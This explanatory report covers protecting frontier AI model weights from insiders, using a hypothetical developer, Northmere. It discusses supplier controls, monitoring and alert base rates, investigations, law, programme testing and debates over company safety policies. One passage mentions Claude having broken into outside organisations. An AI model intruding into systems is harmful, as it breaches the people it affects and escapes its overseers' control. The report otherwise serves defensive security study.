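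Having Northmere run the tests makes sense only as a fallback. In that case, Alder should send someone to watch and withhold some of the tests from Northmere until the day they are run. Alder should also get a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which an auditor could later compare with the released model. Alder's report should state that Northmere ran the tests.

Good access doesn't guarantee an independent result. Northmere's security staff can see what Alder is doing both in the room and in the remote environment, so they must keep Alder's methods from the team that trains the model. If Northmere can also stop Alder from publishing, readers have little reason to trust the result under either arrangement.

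### Cloud and data-centre staff

Northmere knows who Alder's four researchers are. If one of its two storage systems is in a cloud company's data centre, though, many other people may have access to it. The cloud company employs administrators, support engineers, technicians who replace broken parts, and guards, and it may rent the building from a landlord with staff of its own. Northmere will never meet most of these people, and a developer's public commitments may not count them as insiders. Hurel and colleagues consider access to computing infrastructure the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

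Some cloud companies try to remove their own staff's access to customers' data. Amazon Web Services says that its Nitro servers, which run most of its newer rented machines, give its employees no way to log in or to read a customer's memory. In 2023 it added this to its terms of service, and NCC Group, a security company it hired, reviewed the design and found no gaps. Removing access is much better than promising to watch administrators closely. But a design review doesn't cover every machine, and customers still have to trust the engineers who write and release the servers' software.

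Some cloud companies give people supervised access to their systems. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the commands on their behalf, but many lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. The report did not establish that anyone had exploited this weakness. Microsoft said within days that its teams in China would no longer support those systems.

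A guard who escorts a technician in a server room can watch him work but may not know whether he has opened the right machine. Northmere's contract therefore requires an escort who understands the job and has a written list of the parts to be replaced. The technicians destroy failed disks on site, because returning a disk to its manufacturer would also hand over the data on it.

Northmere also encrypts its stored weights with keys that the cloud company doesn't hold, and uses confidential computing to protect the weights while the model runs.

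Large developers can negotiate such terms, but smaller ones usually get the standard contract. Few cloud companies are big enough to run frontier models, and some of them compete with their customers. Google, for example, rents computers to Anthropic and also develops Gemini. Nothing public suggests that Google's cloud staff have misused this position, but Anthropic has more reason than most customers to want protection that doesn't depend on their goodwill.

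### What contracts require and how they fail

Northmere's contracts with suppliers and testers allow only named people to log in and forbid shared accounts, but the contractor in the Mythos case may well have been a named user. Northmere also ties each login to a physical key and a laptop it manages, so a contractor can't give friends access just by sending them a password. These controls won't stop a bribed contractor from logging in and doing what an outsider asks, as the C&M employee allegedly did.

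Every permission has an end date, and Alder's accounts close automatically after 21 days. Expiry usually fails when someone keeps granting extra weeks to finish the report. It also fails when the account closes but an API credential that a researcher created through it still works. After each contract, Northmere needs to check for credentials that still work and confirm that the supplier has deleted any data it received.

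Suppliers normally vet their own staff, and the customer sees only a certificate. The suppliers' staff also change. If a security firm assigns 50 guards to Northmere and 40% leave each year, their replacements include 20 guards a year whom nobody considered when Northmere signed the contract. Northmere asks for the same checks on suppliers' staff as on its own people with the same access, and inspects a sample of the records each year.

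Logs are more useful if Northmere keeps them, because a supplier's administrator may be able to alter the supplier's own logs, and the supplier may be slow to hand over embarrassing ones. But logs can't record a phone pointed at a screen. Someone also has to read them, and Anthropic had the record of the January incident for months before it looked in the right place.

A supplier may not pass work to a subcontractor without Northmere's approval, and the subcontractor has to accept the same terms. A rule like this would not have prevented the Mercor breach, which came through LiteLLM, open-source software that a company can install without signing anything. Northmere therefore also asks suppliers for a list of the software that handles its data. The list will be long and soon out of date, so Northmere also tries to limit what a supplier could lose. It gives people who rate answers a made-up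 name for each model, and doesn't use that name inside the company. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that an Anthropic contractor had left guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Claude in a folder that anyone online could open. The contractor exposed the document without the involvement of a dishonest employee or a hacker, though there was no sign that anyone had misused it.

Suppliers must tell Northmere about a breach within 24 hours. But they can't report a breach they haven't noticed, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into didn't know until Anthropic told them. A supplier that expects to lose its contract will also want to be very sure before it reports a breach. Northmere starts the 24 hours at the first reasonable suspicion. It promises not to end a contract merely because the supplier reported a breach, but it does end contracts with suppliers that hide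 one.

None of this helps much unless Northmere can cut a supplier off at once. In October 2026 intruders reached Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through another company's business software. Anthropic closed off the access and disabled the software the same day, and said that nobody had reached its weights, according to Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026). A developer can probably manage for a while without its sales software, but switching off the cloud company that runs its models would cut off its customers too, so Northmere has to arrange an alternative in advance.

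Northmere's lawyers also want suppliers to pay for any losses. A large cloud company could cover a large loss, but usually limits its liability in the contract. A small supplier might agree to unlimited liability and then go bankrupt. The clause is still worth having, since it gives the supplier's managers a reason to take the other terms seriously, but Northmere shouldn't give anyone more access because of it.

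## Monitoring for misuse and responding to a suspicion

Northmere has cut the number of people who can request its weights to 40, but any of them could still misuse their access, and thousands of others could help a thief in smaller ways. Software can record what all these people do and flag unusual activity. Someone then has to interpret each alert, and most will point to an innocent person.

### What a company logs and how it reads the logs

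Large companies commonly record logins, file access, email, web traffic and the use of removable drives. Northmere also records each request to use the weights, each operation on a weight file, the amount of data leaving each system, and badge swipes. It immediately sends a copy of every log to separate storage, so that an administrator who misuses a system can't edit the record. Investigators are insiders too, so another team reads a log of their searches.

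Northmere keeps these logs for two years. Ding's first alleged upload came about 19 months before Google learned of his other company, so an employer that deleted logs after 90 days would have had no record of how the copying began.

Companies check logs in two ways. One is to write fixed rules that raise an alert whenever a specific event occurs, such as someone opening a weight file without an approved request. A rule works from its first day, and an investigator can see why it raised an alert. But it catches only what its author anticipated, and people who know the rule can work around it, as Ding allegedly did when he changed the form of Google's files before moving them.

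The other way is to use software that learns how each person usually behaves and flags departures from it. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin (2025), in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, trained such a system on data without anomalies so that it could learn normal behaviour. A real company can't be sure that its old logs are so clean. If someone has copied files every Friday for a year, the software will treat this as normal for that person. It will also flag people who have changed teams, come back from leave or started working nights to meet a deadline.

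Northmere relies mainly on fixed rules to monitor access to its weights, because so few people now have a legitimate reason to touch the files that almost any exception is worth checking. It uses learned patterns of behaviour for its research documents, which hundreds of people open every day for reasons too varied to list in rules.

### How often an alert is right

The chance that a flagged staff member is malicious depends on three numbers. The detection rate, s, is the share of malicious staff the system flags. The base rate, p, is the share of all staff who are malicious. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of innocent staff the system flags.

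In a company of N people, N·p are malicious, and the system flags s·p·N of them. The other N·(1−p) are innocent, and it flags f·(1−p)·N of those. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts cancels N, so the chance that an alert is right is:

s·p / (s·p + f·(1−p))

Nobody knows what share of people at an AI company are malicious, but suppose that 5 of the 5,000 people at Northmere are. Suppose also that the system flags 80% of malicious people and 1% of innocent ones, which would make it a good detector. It would raise 4 true alerts and about 50 false ones.

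| What triggers an alert | Malicious people flagged, of 5 | Innocent people flagged, of 4,995 | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Two independent signals | 3.2 | 0.5 | 86% |
| Two signals that innocent people often trigger together | 3.2 | 15 | 18% |
| One narrow rule that flags 0.01% of innocent people | 4 | 0.5 | 89% |

An alert from the single signal raises the chance that someone is malicious from 0.1% to 7%, which justifies looking further but is far too low to support an accusation.

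Requiring two signals greatly reduces false alarms if the signals are independent, because only 1% of 1% of innocent people, or 0.01%, trigger both. It also catches fewer malicious people. Only 80% of 80%, or 64%, trigger both, so on average the system finds 3.2 of the 5 malicious people.

Signals are rarely independent, though. A researcher racing to finish an experiment may work at night, download more than usual and open unfamiliar folders, all for the same innocent reason. If 30% of the innocent people who trigger the first signal also trigger the second, as in the third row of the table, most of the benefit of combining the signals disappears. Two products may also report the same login record as two separate signals. Among thieves, a link between the signals may raise the number caught above 3.2, because careless thieves trigger both, but careful thieves trigger neither and are missed.

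The narrow rule in the last row does as well as two independent signals, and Northmere can write such rules because it has already restricted access. But 80% is an optimistic detection rate for a narrow rule, because a rule about weight files won't detect someone photographing a research plan.

A false-positive rate also means little without a time period. If the 1% is monthly, Northmere will have about 600 false alerts a year. Watching fewer people reduces the number of false alerts but doesn't make each alert more reliable. Among the 40 people on the list, the first signal would flag 0.4 innocent people on average, so the security team could examine every alert properly.

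### The polygraph

The US Department of Energy faced this problem long before AI companies did, when it used polygraphs (lie detectors) to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated the results of such screening for a hypothetical 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, which is the same base rate as Northmere's.

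If the polygraph were set to catch 80% of the spies, 8 of the 10 would fail it, along with 1,598 loyal employees, so only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. An examiner could adjust the test so that only 39 loyal employees failed, but then 8 of the 10 spies would pass. Both calculations assume a more accurate polygraph than the research supports.

In all 57 studies that the Council used to estimate accuracy, examiners asked about specific incidents, usually mock crimes. Screening is harder because the questions are vague. For example, an honest employee may not know whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Spies can also train themselves to alter the responses the machine measures.

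The Council still thought that polygraphs might deter people from breaking rules and prompt some to confess, mainly because people believe they work. It recommended using a failed test only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee. It also warned that agencies may relax their other precautions if they trust the test too much. The Department of Energy later cut its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

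Private employers once used polygraphs widely. An estimated 400,000 American workers a year suffered because they wrongly failed one, according to Senate testimony cited in Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002). The federal ban that followed exempts government agencies.

### How well recent detection software does

Much of the published research uses a synthetic dataset from Carnegie Mellon's CERT centre, which simulates the computer activity of an invented company in 2010 and 2011. One version has 1,000 employees, 70 of them malicious, and a later one has 2,000, 99 of them malicious, according to *Insight-LLM* (2025). At the smaller version's base rate of 7%, an alert from Northmere's single signal would be right 86% of the time instead of 7%, with no change to the detector.

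False alerts are a problem even with so many culprits. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports a test on the smaller version in which a system of rules and thresholds raised about 80 false alerts a day. Requiring several kinds of evidence cut this to about 6 a day, which is still some 2,300 a year for a company of 1,000. Another system raised a false alert only every two or three days, but it caught almost nobody. The paper wrongly describes CERT as a real enterprise dataset.

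Researchers have started to use language models as analysts. In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) use one model to score events, ten at a time, on 17 indicators, such as activity outside working hours or use of removable drives. Another model goes through the scores in sequence and identifies which events belong to an attack. This worked much better than having one model analyze raw logs. On CERT data, the best version beat an earlier language-model system by 11.4 percentage points on F1, a score that combines how many attacks a system finds with how often its alerts are right.

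But they tested it only on logs from the 99 malicious employees, and 46% of the samples contained malicious activity. They acknowledge that the results don't reflect the base rate in the full dataset. The test therefore can't show how often the system would flag the other 1,901 people. The researchers also chose their indicators to cover the attacks described in the dataset's documentation, but a company trying to detect a theft won't have such a description beforehand.

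CERT also leaves out much of modern office life. *Chimera* (Yu et al., 2025), which presents a newer dataset, notes that CERT's logs contain little meaningful text. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) reports that existing detection methods score an average F1 of 0.99 on CERT and 0.83 on the *Chimera* dataset. Both datasets are simulations, so the score at a real company could be even lower.

Flynt built a simulated company and asked ten language models to find the insider threats in it. One insider, Jax, tricks a colleague named Chris over the phone and then logs in to Chris's account. All ten models linked the call to the login and identified both Jax and a second, disgruntled insider. Eight of them also flagged Chris. The two that ruled him out, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2, detected that he had been working normally on his usual device that day while someone else used his account from an unfamiliar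 one.

The models also differed in how many innocent people they flagged before any attack had begun, from 2% (one person out of 48) to 81%. At Northmere, the 2% rate would mean flagging about 105 innocent people. A third insider, who had merely pasted a password into some code, produced only one signal, so a stage that required two would have missed him. Flynt added a separate scan for cases like his.

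This is a small test by one independent researcher, with three insiders, and newer models may do better. It still suggests using a language model to collect the records and propose explanations, including innocent ones, and having people decide whether to suspect anyone.

### Missed warnings and wrongful accusations

People, too, can notice misuse and fail to stop it. Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who looked after computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. His job gave him access to classified networks, and he posted secret documents to friends on Discord. In September 2022, colleagues saw him taking notes on classified intelligence. His superiors told him to stop, and told him again in October. In January 2023, someone saw him reading material unrelated to his job. The FBI arrested him that April, and he is serving 15 years in prison.

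The Air Force's inspector general found that members of Jack Teixeira's unit failed to act properly after at least four security incidents, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. Some of those who knew most deliberately withheld the full details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people.

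Their fear had some basis, because investigators do overreact. In May 2015, armed FBI agents arrested Xi Xiaoxing, who chaired the physics department at Temple University, and held his wife and daughters at gunpoint. Prosecutors accused him of emailing colleagues in China about a "pocket heater", an American company's device for making superconducting films, but the emails were about a different technology, based on Xi's own research. Prosecutors dropped the case that September, but by then Temple had suspended him as chair and barred him from contacting his graduate students, as Judge Krause (2023) recounts in *Xi v. Haugen*.

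Xi says the heater's inventor told the lead FBI agent that the emails weren't about his device, and that the agent told prosecutors the opposite. The appeal court assumed this was true only to decide whether the lawsuit could continue. It let Xi's claims against the government proceed, but not his claims against the agent. The case was still open in May 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Xi v. Haugen*.

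In both cases, the people making the decision lacked a crucial fact that someone else had. Teixeira's colleagues withheld evidence against him and, if Xi is right, the FBI agent withheld evidence in Xi's favour. Northmere therefore asks managers to pass on every security incident, however small. Before Northmere accuses anyone of taking a file, an engineer who hasn't been told the suspect's name has to check what the file is. The two practices support each other, since colleagues are more willing to report something if they expect a careful response.

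Tips also need checking. A visiting scholar at the University of Kansas quarrelled with Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemical engineering professor, over credit for a paper. She demanded $300,000 and threatened to report him as a "tech spy". When he ignored her, she sent the FBI an anonymous tip and later impersonated other people to make more accusations, according to Colorado Lawyer's *United States v. Tao* (2024). Investigators who counted these as separate sources would have mistaken one person's accusations for those of several people.

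Tao was one of about two dozen academics charged under the Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. In 2024 an appeals court threw out his last remaining conviction, for making a false statement, according to South China Morning Post's *US professor Feng ‘Franklin’ Tao wins reversal of conviction*. In July 2026 he sued the university, alleging that it had acted on the tip and built a case against him. The university had not responded by mid-August, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Kansas professor falsely accused of espionage wants university to pay for firing* (2026). Tao lost a tenured job and now has an untenured one in Arizona.

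### Responding to an alert

Suppose Northmere receives an alert about Ben, one of its interpretability researchers. On three nights, at about 2 a.m., his account requested far more of the model's internal values than usual.

Three people, one each from security, legal and personnel, meet that morning. NIST's security catalogue calls for a team from several disciplines. The draft SL5 standard's page on this control, *Insider Threat Program*, says the programme should suspend access when signs of risk emerge, and warns that using personnel records raises privacy concerns. At Northmere, only the personnel member opens Ben's file. She tells the other two only what is relevant to the alert, and nobody tells Ben's manager yet.

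The group looks first for an innocent explanation. It finds that the requests on the first two nights came from an AI agent that Ben had started for an approved experiment. Those on the third night came from a laptop that Northmere doesn't recognise. Ben may have used the laptop himself, or someone may have stolen his login, as Jax stole Chris's.

Before anyone talks to Ben, the group preserves the evidence. It stops the automatic deletion of relevant logs and has a specialist make an exact copy of his work laptop's drive. It records who handles each item and when. Colleagues mustn't open the files out of curiosity, because doing so can change the file dates that a court might later rely on.

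Northmere then decides whether to restrict Ben's access quietly or openly. Quiet measures include lowering his egress limit and sending his requests to a second approver. These let Northmere keep watching and do Ben little harm if he is innocent. But they work only until he asks about them, because if Northmere lies to him and he is innocent, it will have trouble regaining his trust. Suspending his access openly stops him from taking more, but if he is guilty, it also alerts him, and he could destroy whatever he has at home or leave the country.

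Northmere can use its egress limits to make this choice. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief could have taken at most 3% of a one-terabyte model in three nights, so Northmere can accept the risk of watching for another day or two. A whole model could leave the servers behind its public API in two and a half days, so Northmere would cut off an account there first and investigate afterwards.

American companies generally have no duty to report a theft of trade secrets, so Northmere has to decide when to call the FBI. It calls at once if there are signs that a foreign government is involved, if the suspect is about to leave the country, or if the evidence is somewhere that can be searched only with a warrant, such as a home or a personal cloud account. It doesn't call about a single unexplained alert. When it calls, it speaks to an agent it has already met and reports the innocent explanations along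 with the suspicious facts. The FBI may ask it to leave the suspect's access in place while agents watch. Northmere should agree only if the suspect can't use that access to reach the weights.

Next, Northmere's investigators establish which files the account reached, how much data left, where it went, and whether the thief also had the keys to decrypt it. They look for the same pattern in other accounts. They compare the stored weights with an earlier cryptographic fingerprint, in case someone altered the model instead of copying it. If logs are missing, they have to assume that the thief took everything the account could reach.

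Most cases will end harmlessly. Perhaps Ben's laptop broke and a colleague lent him an unregistered spare. Northmere then closes the case, restores his access and records that he did nothing wrong, so the alert doesn't count against him later. If he noticed the investigation, someone should explain it and apologise.

### If the weights have left

Northmere can't recall the weights, but acting in the first hours may still help. If the thief has only part of the model, cutting off every account and connection involved may keep the copy incomplete. If the copy is on a known laptop in the United States, a court may be able to order its seizure. In extraordinary cases, the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a judge do this without warning the person who has it. A court order won't help if the copy is on a foreign government's servers.

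If someone has posted the model publicly, Northmere can ask the website to remove it. This works best before many people have downloaded the file, and it hardly works at all on a file-sharing network such as the one where LLaMA spread. Northmere can also ask cloud companies to look out for anyone running the model on rented chips, but they won't detect a thief who has enough chips of his own. A signed promise that the thief has deleted every copy is useful in a lawsuit, but it doesn't prove that he has.

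Northmere should then prepare for someone to use the model without its safeguards. It should tell the government frankly what the model can do. If the model is good at finding software flaws, Northmere can run its own copy to find them first and help the software's makers fix them. Keeping the theft secret would spare Northmere some embarrassment, but the people at risk would have less time to prepare. California's SB 53 requires a report to the state only if the theft of a frontier model's weights results in death or injury, so in the early days Northmere will have to decide for itself whether to disclose the theft.

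### The trade-secret and economic-espionage statutes

Two crimes in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 cover most thefts of this kind. Trade-secret theft means knowingly taking a trade secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, while intending or knowing that this will harm the owner. It carries up to 10 years in prison. Economic espionage means taking a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or a body or agent acting for one. It carries up to 15 years.

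The judge in Ding's case let only the theft convictions stand, which shows how much harder espionage is to prove than theft. In June 2026, he had already rejected Ding's argument that prosecutors improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*).

Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it and it is valuable because others don't know it. Model weights would almost certainly qualify at a company like Northmere, whose access list and approval records would be evidence of such measures. They might not qualify at a company that left checkpoints in open folders. An employee who published weights out of conviction might also argue that he didn't intend anyone to benefit economically. No court appears to have considered that argument for a frontier model.

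Access limits also matter under the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed their authorised access merely by using it for a bad purpose. An employee who opens a weight file to steal it may therefore not break that law if her login allows her to open the file, but she probably does if she gets into a part of the system that is closed to her.

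### Legal limits on monitoring

American employers have wide freedom to monitor their own systems. Federal law generally forbids intercepting communications but makes an exception if one party consents, which is why companies ask new staff to acknowledge monitoring. California requires everyone on a confidential call to consent before anyone records it, so an employee's consent doesn't cover the other people on the call. An employer also can't access an employee's personal email just because the password is saved on a work laptop. California's privacy law requires large employers to tell staff what personal information they collect.

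Labour law restricts what a company may look for. The National Labor Relations Act protects most non-managerial employees when they discuss pay and conditions or try to organise a union, and employers may not spy on these activities. Software that looks for disgruntled staff may conflict with this rule. In Flynt's simulation, one sign of an insider was a sour turn in her messages to colleagues. At a real company, many such messages would be legitimate complaints about work, so Northmere doesn't score the tone of what its staff write.

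The federal polygraph ban has an exception for investigating a specific loss. An employer may ask an employee to take a test if the employee had access to the missing property and is reasonably suspected of involvement. The employee can refuse, and the employer can't dismiss anyone on the result alone. Northmere doesn't ask employees to take these tests because of the Council's findings.

European rules are stricter. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. It said courts should consider whether the employer gave notice, how far the monitoring went, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. European regulators rarely accept an employee's consent as freely given, so a company needs another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion.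 The EU also bars employers from using AI to infer emotions from people's faces or voices at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In Germany, a works council, which represents the staff, usually has to agree before an employer introduces monitoring software, so a company with an office there should consult it long before buying any.

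## Testing a programme and judging a company's claims

Northmere has to test its insider-risk controls by setting up situations where it already knows the right answer. It can't judge the programme by the thefts it has stopped, because a year without a known theft could mean that the controls worked, that nobody tried, or that someone succeeded without being detected.

### Access audits

Northmere searches for stray copies of its weights every quarter. To test the search, an auditor from another team hides 20 harmless files, each as large as a real checkpoint, around the company's storage. The search finds 17 of them, or 85%, along with six real copies that nobody had recorded. If it finds real copies equally well, there were about seven (6 ÷ 0.85), so one is probably still undiscovered. But the auditor may have hidden the files in obvious places, in which case more than one real copy is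 probably undiscovered.

The auditor also reads a random sample of 60 of the year's 6,000 approved access requests and finds nothing wrong. If 300 of the 6,000 had been improper, the sample would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. If only six had been improper, it would have had a 94% chance of missing them all. A clean audit is therefore good evidence against widespread carelessness but poor evidence against a single theft. It also can't show whether the people on the access list are honest.

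### Simulated approaches to staff

Northmere hires a firm to pose as a consultancy. The firm messages 200 staff, offers each a fee for an hour's advice, and slips in a question about storage. Ninety of the staff (45%) report the message.

If a real recruiter approached only one person, the chance of a report would be 45%. If he sent the same message to ten people, and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would report it would be 1 − 0.55^10, or 99.7%. So even a mediocre reporting rate protects the company fairly well against a mass campaign, but not against a recruiter who picks one employee carefully.

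A high rate means that staff recognise this kind of message and know whom to tell, but not that an employee in debt would report a friend of six months who offers $500,000. Wei went ahead although he had recognised his recruiter as a spy within days.

The exercise stops once someone reports the message, declines or agrees to a call. Northmere doesn't offer staff money for a file to see who accepts, because the offer might tempt someone who would never otherwise have received one. Nobody poses as a journalist, regulator or union organiser, since that could deter staff from lawful conversations. Northmere tells everyone that such tests happen, but doesn't tell managers which staff failed to report the message.

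### Outside teams with a junior employee's permissions

Next, Northmere gives an outside team a contractor's laptop, login and badge for four weeks, and asks it to reach a dummy file that the company protects exactly like model weights. The monitoring staff don't know about the test, but one senior person does, so that nobody mistakes it for a real theft and calls the FBI.

Northmere needs to know how far the team got and whether and when anyone noticed. If the team tries for four weeks without reaching the file and nobody notices, the access limits worked but the monitoring failed. If the team starts copying the file on day 9 and an alert stops it on day 11, the egress limit of 10 gigabytes a day has kept the loss to about 2% of a terabyte.

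A pass means this team couldn't do it in four weeks under these rules. The team wasn't allowed to bribe or threaten anyone, and an intelligence service could wait two years for its recruit to move to a job with more access. A company can also pass by hiring a weak team, so the test report should list everything the team tried. Northmere runs another test with the permissions of one of the 40 people who can request weights. If it tested only contractors' accounts, it would learn little about the insiders who could do the most harm.

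### Drills

A drill begins with an invented alert, such as a researcher's account sending out part of a model on a Friday evening. In a tabletop drill, staff talk through their response, while in a live drill they carry it out by closing the account and disconnecting the supplier. Northmere's live drill reveals a delay that a tabletop drill would have missed. Staff close the account in 11 minutes but take six hours to disconnect the supplier, because the only manager who can authorise it is on a plane.

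A drill can't show that the company would have noticed the theft, because someone announces the alert. Drills can also train people to assume guilt. In half of Northmere's scenarios the suspect is innocent, and a team that suspends everyone fails.

Anthropic promised exercises of this kind in the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its framework for managing catastrophic risks. The scenarios included "a security incident involving model weights".

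### What to count

Between tests, which happen a few times a year, Northmere's board follows a handful of figures. A manager under pressure could improve each of them without making the weights safer.

| Measure | How to game it | A figure that is harder to game |
|---|---|---|
| People with standing access to weights | Call the access temporary and keep renewing it | Hours of access per person per week |
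| Days to remove a leaver | Report the average, and count only the main login | The slowest case, counting every account and credential |
| Share of simulated approaches reported | Send clumsy messages, or announce the week | The rate when an outside firm chooses the message and the date |
| Share of access requests refused | Refuse trivial requests, then approve them the next day | Share of planted improper requests that approvers refuse |
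| Time to close an alert | Close alerts without reading them | Share of planted alerts that investigators resolve correctly |

Averages are especially easy to abuse. If Northmere closes the accounts of 740 of its 750 leavers on their last day and the other ten after 90 days, the average delay is only 1.2 days, even though ten people could use their old logins for three months.

A company can similarly eliminate standing access on paper without reducing how long staff have access. Someone on the list who makes three requests a week has six hours of access if each permission lasts two hours. If each lasts three days, that person may have access all week, and Northmere could still truthfully report that nobody has standing access.

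Northmere has someone outside the insider-risk team calculate the figures, and no one's bonus depends on them.

### What the three companies promise

Outsiders rarely see such figures and have to rely on what companies publish. In those documents, whether a sentence is a promise can depend on a single verb. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* all mention insiders.

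| Company | Operative words | What they amount to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections"; plans to search logs for "concerning behavior by insiders" | A promise to keep existing controls, and a goal of wider monitoring |
| Google DeepMind | Extra measures "may include" "dedicated insider risk teams" and background checks | An aim of addressing insider threats, with no promise of any particular measure |
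| OpenAI | "Personnel (employees and contractors) are screened and subject to regular training" | A statement that screening happens, with no stated depth |

OpenAI's wording is the plainest and explicitly includes contractors. But a company could make the same statement if all it did was check criminal records once and show everyone a video each year. OpenAI also lists "multi-party approval" among its protections for unreleased weights, but doesn't say which actions need it.

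Google DeepMind gives more detail about possible measures. Its "Security Level 2+" adds measures against insiders to RAND's SL2, which doesn't cover them. It recommends this level, for example, for models that could greatly help someone carry out a cyberattack. It also allows itself to decide that weaker security is adequate, for instance if other companies protect similar models no better. The framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability", according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

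Google writes in its framework that its baseline controls deal effectively with "insider misuse", so it needs no additional ones. This claim appears in a section on how people use models after release, and seems to be about staff using a model to cause harm, not about staff stealing it.

Anthropic has the most ambitious plan, an "eyes on everything" system in which AI would search records of all critical development work for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It sets out such plans in a public roadmap whose goals it calls "not hard commitments". Anthropic also grades its own progress. In *Previous goals*, for example, it records that it completed a goal nearly three months early, in October 2026, for testing its safeguards against misuse.

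None of the three companies states how many people can reach its weights. After OpenAI revised its separate, voluntary *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, a critic asked in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* for the company to disclose more useful information, such as which attackers it does not plan to withstand and which attacks skilled testers had tried without success. OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

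A company takes a risk when it names the attackers it doesn't expect to stop, as Anthropic did in 2025, because critics can then hold it to stopping the others on its list.

### The dispute over ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. The RSP said that such models would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It listed "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees" among those attackers.

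A footnote then excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". "Sophisticated" referred to a person's access to "systems that process model weights", not to their skill. Anthropic had widened this exclusion on 14 May, the same month it first applied the standard. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. For weapons such as biological ones, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through jailbreaks, which get round a model's refusals, than through theft, and added that relatively few employees would be capable of theft. But one employee could post a stolen copy online, which would also give large numbers of people the model, as the LLaMA leak did. The argument therefore depends on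 employees being very unlikely to do this.

Later that year, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) argued that the company was breaking its promise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres. Habryka wrote that if a senior executive at one of them ordered it, a corporate espionage team could get physical access to the machines and probably extract the weights. He took the "insiders" excluded by the footnote to be Anthropic's own staff, so on his reading Anthropic had still promised to withstand attacks by people at the cloud companies.

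Habryka thought such a theft unlikely. He put the chance at about 6% that any of the three companies would consider it worth the risk within a year. He objected that Anthropic wasn't doing something it had promised in its policy, but he didn't call its choice reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, without exceptions. Another Anthropic employee wrote that the threat Habryka described was out of scope because the footnote covered it, and cited CISA's broad definition of insiders. These answers are compatible because Anthropic could apply the same standard in every data centre and still treat the people with the most access as out of scope.

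Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while the readers he consulted expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights. The employee later said that "sophisticated insiders" had seemed to mean people with that authorisation, and was "not sure" why the footnote referred to access to systems instead.

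If only people with permission to open the weights count as sophisticated insiders, the exclusion doesn't cover cloud administrators who run the machines without that permission, and Habryka's objection applies again.

Habryka was right that the wording was unclear. The changelog also slightly favours his reading, since its reason for the exclusion refers to a small number of "employees". But he didn't show that anyone at a cloud company could take the weights, and outsiders couldn't check Clinton's assurance.

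Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The July 2026 version keeps the ASL-3 protections, but commits Anthropic to delays only in scenarios that depend on what its competitors do. It no longer lists the controls that future capability levels will require.

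The new policy uses much stronger language about insiders. It recommends that, once models can automate AI research, "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. This would require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. In the July text, the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" it on its own. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, however, welcomed the change as a requirement to protect against insiders.

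Anthropic still doesn't define "insider" in the policy, or say whether cloud companies' staff count as insiders. The 2025 text was specific enough for Habryka to accuse the company of breaking it, which would be harder for a critic to do with the current text.

### Who checks

Anthropic plans to commission an outside review of its compliance with the policy about once a year. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company had published its reports on schedule without testing any insider controls. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for plans to audit a sample of its security controls and bring in expert outside testers. The current policy doesn't repeat those requirements.

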